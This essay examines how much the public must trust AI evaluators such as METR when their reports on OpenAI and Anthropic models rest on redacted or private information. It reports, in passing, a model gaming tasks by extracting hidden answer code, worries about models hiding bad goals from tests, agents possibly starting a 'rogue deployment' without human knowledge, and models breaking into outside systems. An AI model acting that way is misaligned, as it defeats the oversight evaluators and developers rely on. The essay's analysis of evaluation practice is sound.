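An outside evaluator's report often can't state the facts behind its conclusion, because they are secret. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for drawing a public conclusion from private facts without stating them. He doesn't mean the term as criticism and expects to choose a milder one. "The company monitors 10% of these sessions" would not count as evidence-laundering, even though readers can't check the figure, because it states the fact. "We saw private data, and the monitoring looks adequate" would count. Readers have to rely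 on the evaluator's honesty in both cases, but in the second they also rely on its judgement.

The secrets may belong to the developer or to the evaluator, which might, for example, be keeping its test questions private.

### What readers of three reports have to trust

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task the model could handle, but the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's work was mainly fact production, and Buck classifies tests of this kind as concealing the evaluator's secrets but not the company's. Readers have to trust that METR's private tasks were sensible and that it counted the cheating correctly. OpenAI's communications and legal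 staff also had to approve the text, so readers have to trust that METR did not accept a misleading edit.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) analyzes Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through harmful actions of its own. METR agreed, but was uncertain about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also objected to Anthropic's use of a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them.

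Anthropic gave METR five passages that it had removed from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR marked some of its objections as "resolved by private correspondence", and two of these show how much the amount of trust can vary within a single report:

- METR had wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning mentioned its decisions to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic replied that it generally did, and METR published the answer. Readers have to believe Anthropic, but they know what it said.
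- METR had wanted to know why the model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. Anthropic explained the cause, and METR dropped the objection without revealing the explanation. Readers can't tell whether they would have found it convincing.

METR said that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions. However, its review of an earlier Anthropic report relied partly on redacted information. In *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the low risk extended to Claude Opus 4.1 "based on redacted information shared with us". METR also published a checklist of assumptions it had asked Anthropic to confirm, but did not publish Anthropic's answers.

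For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR ran a pilot with four developers in which it both tested their internal models and analysed what they told it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Buck finds only slight evidence-laundering here, because the main thing METR left out was which company each finding came from. Readers can therefore learn something about the industry, but they can't tell which of the four companies to worry about most.

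| Report | Kind of work | Main facts left out | What readers take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | Producing facts | METR's private tasks | That the tasks were good and the scoring was right |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report | Analysing evidence | Five passages and some private replies | Anthropic's replies, and METR's judgement of the unpublished ones |
| Frontier Risk Report | Both | Which company did what | The companies' answers, and that METR summarised them fairly |

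Buck sees a trade-off behind the anonymity in the Frontier Risk Report. Comparing companies by name pressures the worst one to improve, but it also gives every company more to lose by sharing secrets. An evaluator that mainly wants to inform people about the overall level of risk may therefore do better without such comparisons.

### Access is not yet evidence

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about developers' promises to give outsiders access. If six evaluators spend four months at a company, the public knows they had a chance to find something, but it has no evidence until they publish what they saw.

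Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a developer might prefer to have outsiders review relevant information on the public's behalf. Some of it could help criminals or competitors if made public, so the company gives it to evaluators and has them publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Three weeks after the announcement, METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic's research gave the public the conclusions but much less of the evidence.

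Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could make the difficult judgements themselves. Other developers could also copy safety methods that worked, since they learn about each other's work mostly from what is published. And a company would gain less from hiring a friendly evaluator, because experts would notice if the evaluator's conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

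Cotra's own example is the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The investigators published their methods, though not their code or the prompts they gave their AI tools, and Cotra thinks a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the people who wrote them. That may be true of a careful reader with Cotra's training. Everyone else benefits indirectly, because another expert could have spoken up if the investigators had misread the evidence.

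Publishing evidence doesn't let outsiders check where it came from. Holz writes in *Who checks what AI can do?* that when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their research models had broken into other organisations' systems, nobody outside those companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

Evaluators also disagree about what they should produce. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public. Cotra thinks it is too early for this, because companies' present claims are too vague to test and leave out important questions. A verdict on a specific claim is much easier for the public to follow than a long investigation. But the developer writes the claims, so a company could pass every test and still have said nothing about its worst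 problem. For now, open-ended investigations are probably more likely to find such a problem, and evaluators could turn what they learn into claims to test in later assessments.

### When a developer discloses nothing

Evaluators who compare developers have to decide how to rate those that disclose little. AI Lab Watch, a website that rated AI companies, at first gave Google a poor security rating because Google had said little about its security. According to Buck, some people at Google DeepMind said that this made the ratings less credible or useful.

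Suppose three developers would score 80, 50 and 20 out of 100 for security if an evaluator knew everything. If the evaluator gives zero to any developer that discloses nothing, all three gain by disclosing. But if the best one stays silent, perhaps because details of its defences would help attackers, it gets zero. Its employees know the score is wrong and may stop taking the evaluator seriously, even when the evaluator is right about something else.

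The evaluator could instead give a silent developer its best guess. If that guess is the average of 50, the worst developer gains 30 points by hiding. A cleverer evaluator would consider who has a reason to stay silent. Once the best developer has disclosed its 80, the other two average 35, so the middle one also gains by disclosing, and the evaluator can infer that the last one is the worst. In theory, then, the evaluator can penalize silence just by giving its honest best guess. In practice, this works only if disclosure has little other downside for developers and everyone knows that, whereas in AI both good and bad developers have secrets to protect.

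Evaluators could avoid some of this by publishing both a risk estimate with a wide range and a separate score for disclosure. A company that discloses little might get "35, but anywhere from 10 to 80" for security and 2 out of 10 for disclosure. Its employees couldn't easily call the estimate absurd, and the company would still have to explain its low disclosure score. But a newspaper would probably print only one of the two results.

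### What the public says it wants

Surveys suggest that Americans favor independent testing of AI and have little confidence in AI companies or government regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, published in April 2025, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the US government to regulate it effectively. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults who should test AI systems for safety. About seven in ten said independent experts, more than said the government or the companies that make the systems.

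People can easily tell a pollster that independent experts should test AI without knowing who would choose or pay the experts, or whether the AI company could edit their report. Someone who agreed may have imagined a university professor, not an evaluator working under a confidentiality agreement with the company.

The surveys provide less evidence of what people know. In June 2025, nearly half of about 5,000 American adults told Pew they had heard or read a lot about AI, but a person can read a lot about chatbots without learning that anyone outside the company tests them.

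People's trust in a product can also depend on its description. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, showed more than 450 people from over 30 countries pairs of invented AI products and asked which they would trust more. Each person saw one of four randomly chosen descriptions of the same product, some fairly technical and some more like excited news articles. The wording affected some people's answers.

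### Do labels lead people to trust the right systems?

A certificate is a very short report, and studies have reached different results on whether it affects people's trust in AI. In 2023, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people and found that a certification label significantly increased their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, whether the stakes were low or high. In 2024, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals generally made no difference, except that people trusted the AI system more if they trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants in the 2024 study most wanted seals that verified something about the system, but they also understood those seals least.

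The later result fits an idea that Knowles and Richards take from sociology. People can't assess an institution as a whole, so they judge it by the conduct of the representatives they meet. Patients, for example, judge medicine partly by their doctors. On this view, a seal from an unknown AI evaluator would achieve little until people had seen the evaluator do something to earn their trust, such as publicly contradicting a company.

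Scharowski's participants responded to described scenarios, so the experiment couldn't show whether a label helps people tell good systems from bad ones. A better experiment would give some people a sound system and others a flawed one, each with and without a label from an auditor who had examined it. The label would be useful if it raised trust in the sound system but not in the flawed one.

In the mid-2000s, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that carried a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe with websites that didn't. According to an independent safety rating, 5.4% of the certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others, so visitors were wrong to find the seal reassuring. TRUSTe checked little before it issued a seal, and sites with something to hide had more reason to want one. A competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements was a modestly good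 sign. An AI certificate could likewise be a good or bad sign, depending on how hard it is to get.

### Judging an evaluator from outside

A track record is among the most useful of Goldman's cues for choosing an expert, and evaluators can build one faster by publishing forecasts. A common way to score them is the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an evaluator gives each of ten new models an 80% chance that users will get round its safeguards within a month, and this happens to eight of them. Its score is 0.16. Someone who always said 50% would score 0.25, and an optimist who always said 20% would score 0.52. A reader needs no knowledge of AI to see who did best.

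Real forecasts are often harder to score. METR's November estimate suggests that Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of how much AI would speed up AI progress in 2026 was too low, but METR was too uncertain to rule out the top of the forecast range. Developers could help by making claims that can be proved wrong. METR complained, among other things, that the Opus 4.6 report contained few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could do.

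The date of a forecast matters as well. METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, four days after its much deeper study of Anthropic, which covered an early version of the same model. METR says the observations in the summary date from 23 September. If so, they are a fair test of how well METR can judge a model from limited access, but readers have to trust METR about the date. A cryptographic commitment published in September would have proved, without revealing the text, that METR had written it by then.

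Evaluators can build a record of forecasts only if they publish often. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators working inside companies publish a detailed report at least once a quarter.

Published disagreements also help, because a non-expert can see where two experts differ and whether one of them answers the other. The open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum asked companies to encourage this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) is an early example. It was released with two reviews, one from within Anthropic and one from METR. METR agreed with the overall conclusion but thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be reasoning towards bad goals without the tests revealing it. Two outside evaluators with the same access would be a stronger check, since METR and Anthropic's own reviewers all worked from what Anthropic gave them.

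A published review can omit disagreements that appeared in earlier drafts. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic improved its report in response. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published its reviews of both the original and the revised report, and recommended that readers use the first review. Anyone can see that METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones after Anthropic's changes, and an expert can judge whether the changes justified dropping them.

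Publishing raw records lets rivals look for mistakes. After LMArena published comparisons behind Llama 4's high ranking, anyone could see what kind of answers had won. Safety evaluators can't always publish their records, because a transcript of a successful attack may teach others to repeat it. But if anyone can download a model's weights, a rival can run new tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models, 12 of which involved the developer. The other three covered open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

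A plain statement of the evaluator's limits at the top of the report is the easiest practice for a layperson to use. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, begin by saying that their review is fairly lightweight and uses only Anthropic's internal report. They add that Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and that none of their conclusions changed during Anthropic's review. METR opened three other reports in 2026 with similar notes.

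| Subject of METR's report | What METR could see | What the company could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | Two versions of the model, its full reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | OpenAI had to approve it |
| Misalignment risk at Anthropic (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but removed nothing |
| AI's effect on Anthropic's research (November) | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and removed most of the most informative evidence |
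| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | The model and some information from Anthropic | Anthropic could review and edit it before METR signed off |

In these four cases, the report based on the deepest access also had the heaviest disclosed redactions. This is unsurprising, since an evaluator who sees more secrets has more to leave out, but it means readers should still ask what the evaluator published, even when it had "unprecedented access". METR at least disclosed the redactions in its note on the November study, so readers know to ask. An evaluator that had agreed not to disclose them could have published the same conclusions, which would have looked better supported.
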